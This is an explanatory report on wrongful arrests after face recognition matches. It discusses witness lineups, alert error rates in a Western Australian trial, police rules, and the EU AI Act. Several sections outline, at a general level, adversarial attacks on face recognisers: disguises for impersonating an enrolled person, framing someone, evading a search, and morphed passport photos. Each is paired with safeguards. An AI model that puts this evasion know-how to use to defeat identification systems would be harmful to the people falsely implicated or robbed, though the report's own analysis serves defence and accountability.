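The ACLU argues that a lineup built around a face recognition match does not independently confirm the match. Face recognition searches millions of photographs for the person who looks most like the culprit. Police then place that person's photograph among others, called fillers, chosen because they resemble the suspect rather than the culprit. An innocent suspect may therefore look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup, and a witness who remembers the culprit well may pick the suspect for that reason.

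A mistaken identification is even more likely when the fillers, the other people in the lineup, don't resemble the suspect. Richardson said the other men in his lineup looked nothing like him, which would have made him stand out even more. In either situation, an honest, confident witness can still repeat the recogniser's mistake.

By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after false matches. In more than half of these cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup. The count is a minimum. For example, the complaint in Dillon's case does not list Osorio, although police had arrested him more than a year earlier. It is also hard for suspects to report a false match if police describe the search only as "investigative tools".

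The count also doesn't measure how often searches go wrong, because nobody knows the total number of searches and arrests. Florida's database alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the ACLU of Florida.

### Eight wrong alerts in Western Australia

In a police trial in Western Australia, cameras scan people in public places and alert officers when a face matches someone on a watchlist. Eurasia Review's opinion article *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* quotes the police figures for 2026: more than 905,000 faces scanned, 209 alerts and 8 incorrect alerts. The incorrect alerts amount to less than 0.001% of faces scanned but about 4% of alerts, so the error rate depends heavily on which total is used.

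$$\frac{8}{905{,}000} \approx 0.0009\% \qquad\qquad \frac{8}{209} \approx 3.8\%$$

The police published the first percentage, which means that scanning a passer-by has roughly a one in 113,000 chance of causing a wrong alert. An officer who has just received an alert needs the second percentage, which means that about one alert in 26 pointed to the wrong person.

The second percentage also depends on how many wanted people walk past. Suppose the police moved the cameras to a place with equally large crowds but a tenth as many people from the watchlist. Correct alerts would fall from 201 to about 20, while wrong alerts would stay at 8. More than a quarter of all alerts would then be wrong, even though the rate of wrong alerts per scan had not changed.

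Neither percentage includes wanted people whom the cameras missed. Someone who evaded recognition would appear in the 905,000 scans as an ordinary passer-by. The figures also cover only live alerts, not searches that return a ranked list of candidates. Almost everyone on such a list is the wrong person, so these results need much more checking.

### Entering as an enrolled person

None of the four arrests required an attack, and it is impossible to tell from them whether criminals have used patterns optimised against a recogniser. If someone did evade recognition this way, police could be left with much the same list of innocent candidates as a poor photograph would produce. Criminals are known to have altered faces in passport photos by morphing, but morphs do not need such optimisation. The evidence considered here on optimised patterns comes from experiments.

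The most direct way an attack could cause a misidentification is by letting the attacker pass as someone who already has access to a phone, building or account. The attacker needs photographs of that person, a disguise that works on the system's recogniser and preferably several attempts with no attendant watching. The best evidence that this can work is AT3D, the printed piece of face that fooled one phone and one access-control system.

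When an attacker passes as an enrolled person, that person may lose data or property, and the system's log will wrongly record that they came in. If something disappears that night, the log is evidence against them. A strict threshold, liveness checks and a limit on attempts make the attack harder. Requiring a card or PIN as well helps even if the disguise is perfect. Keeping the camera's pictures with the log would let somebody check later who really entered.

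### Laying a false trail to a chosen person

Framing someone through a police search is considerably harder. The target has to be in the gallery, and the disguise has to rank them near the top among millions of people, on a recogniser the attacker probably cannot test. The camera also has to capture the pattern well. A blurred image might hide odd glasses from a detective, but it would destroy much of the detail the attack depends on. Experiments have produced matches with chosen people, but mostly on research systems with small galleries or lenient thresholds.

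Real photographs of the target can produce the same result without an adversarial pattern. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes how Jacksonville police arrested "Nick", a 38-year-old man, after somebody else sent his photographs to an undercover officer. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, reports that the photographs came from Facebook.

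If the photographs really showed Nick, the recogniser matched his face correctly, and the police drew the wrong conclusion about who had sent them. A better recogniser would have made the same match. To avoid the error, the police needed evidence about who controlled the account or phone that sent the pictures.

One idea from 2016 is to fake a person's presence in several cities by having an accomplice in each wear a disguise designed to match that person. Each accomplice would need a separate design, and the cities might use different face recognition systems. If each disguise had an independent 50% chance of working, three disguises would all work only 12.5% of the time.

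Three simultaneous sightings in distant cities would also contradict one another. An investigator who compared them would know that at least two were wrong and might distrust the third. The plan would do more damage if one person had time to travel between the sightings, or if each police force saw only its own result. Phone, payment and work records could expose the plan, as Richardson's timecards exposed an ordinary error.

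### Dodging a search that still returns candidates

If an attacker evades a ranked search, the police may be left with only innocent candidates. The attacker only needs a disguise that lowers their own match score. This kind of attack has the strongest experimental support, including tests of covered eyes, discreet makeup and forehead patches.

The disguise makes a difference only if the culprit's photo is in the gallery. If it isn't, every candidate the search returns is innocent, with or without a disguise. A police force that can handle that common situation safely is therefore also fairly well protected against the consequences of a disguise that prevents a match.

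One safeguard is to reject pictures below a minimum quality. Another is to set a similarity threshold, though this discards some correct leads. Police who search without a threshold can still protect innocent candidates by requiring independent evidence before an arrest or a lineup.

### Corrupting an enrolled photograph

An attacker can also change the stored photograph instead of the face in front of the camera. To do this, the attacker must be able to submit a photograph at registration or have access to the database. The best evidence that this happens is genuine passports containing morphs, which are photographs that blend the faces of two or more people.

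A morph can also endanger the person who lends their identity. If police search passport records with a picture of the other person using the passport, the record they find carries the lender's name. Someone with access to the database could cause a similar error by replacing one photograph with another, without any blending or optimisation.

Osorio's case suggests how much harm wrongly linking a face to a name can do. The detective apparently made the link himself when he decided that a profile under another name belonged to the man in the booking photograph. Taking enrolment photographs under supervision would stop most applicants from submitting altered ones. To guard against later changes, a database needs to record who replaced each photograph and when, and keep the earlier photographs for comparison.

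### Whether people would notice

Human reviewers might catch adversarial matches more easily than ordinary false matches, though this is an inference, not an experimental finding. An ordinary false match tends to pick someone who looks like the culprit, so detectives and witnesses may agree with it. But an adversarial match can pair two people who look nothing alike, as when a face recognition system identified Lujo Bauer as Milla Jovovich.

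A lineup would also be a better test of such a match, because the target would not have been chosen for resembling the culprit. A witness who recognised nobody and guessed among six photographs would pick the target one time in six.

The cases only partly support the first half of this argument. Two witnesses who had spent half an hour with the car seller picked Richardson, which suggests that he looked like the seller. But Osorio looked very different from the man at the bank. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* describes a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest at a casino in Reno, Nevada. In the lawsuit, a former security guard described up to a dozen false matches a day with scores of 100%, sometimes between people with no physical resemblance. He estimated that up to half of the alerts were false, while the casino's security director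 estimated around 10%.

Some attacks could mislead a human reviewer as well as the face recognition system. Morphs and diffusion edits can contain features of the target that people would also recognise. When a culprit wears a disguise to avoid being matched, the people the search returns may still look like the culprit in the parts of the face the disguise left unchanged.

A visible difference helps only if someone acts on it. The Kentucky detective had a clear picture of the suspect and a photograph of Osorio, and he swore that the two matched. A reviewer who expects the software to be right may overlook differences that would be obvious to someone who had not seen the score.

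### Police rules and legal duties

Most police rules treat a face match as a lead that needs further investigation. The departments in Florence and Jacksonville Beach had such policies when their officers arrested the wrong men. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) template policy for local forces also states that a search does not by itself establish probable cause. The Jacksonville Beach policy required officers to make their own identification, but according to the ACLU it did not explain what evidence they needed. An officer could easily have thought a lineup was enough.

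Detroit has a stricter rule, from the 2024 settlement of a lawsuit by Robert Williams, another man wrongly arrested after a false match. Police there may not hold a lineup based on a face match alone, or seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and the lineup that followed it. They have to document independent evidence and get a supervisor's approval. The article in Eurasia Review proposes a similar test, in which investigators set the match aside and see what still connects the suspect to the crime. In Dillon's case, the test would also exclude the lineup, since he was in it only because of the match.

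Laws differ widely within the United States. The ACLU counts at least 20 jurisdictions that have banned police use of face recognition, including San Francisco and Boston, and says that Indiana has a rule similar to Detroit's. In *ICE's Reckless Reliance on Facial Recognition Puts Us All In Danger*, Laperruque (2025) writes that more than half a dozen states have laws under which a match is not a definitive identification. He also cites reports that US immigration officers treat matches from a phone app as definitive, contrary to their department's policy.

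In *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio trial court threw out evidence after a detective left a face recognition search out of a warrant application. An appeals court reversed the ruling in September 2025 and sent the case back, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act restricts police use of live face recognition in public places. It also forbids any decision with adverse legal effects on a person that is based only on such a system's output. Other provisions cover searches with recorded images.

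Article 15 deals with attacks more directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and developers must, where appropriate, address threats that include inputs designed to make a model err. Adversarial glasses and patches fit that description. The duty does not apply yet, because the EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The biometric category excludes systems that only verify a claimed identity, so it will not cover the face recognition that unlocks a phone.
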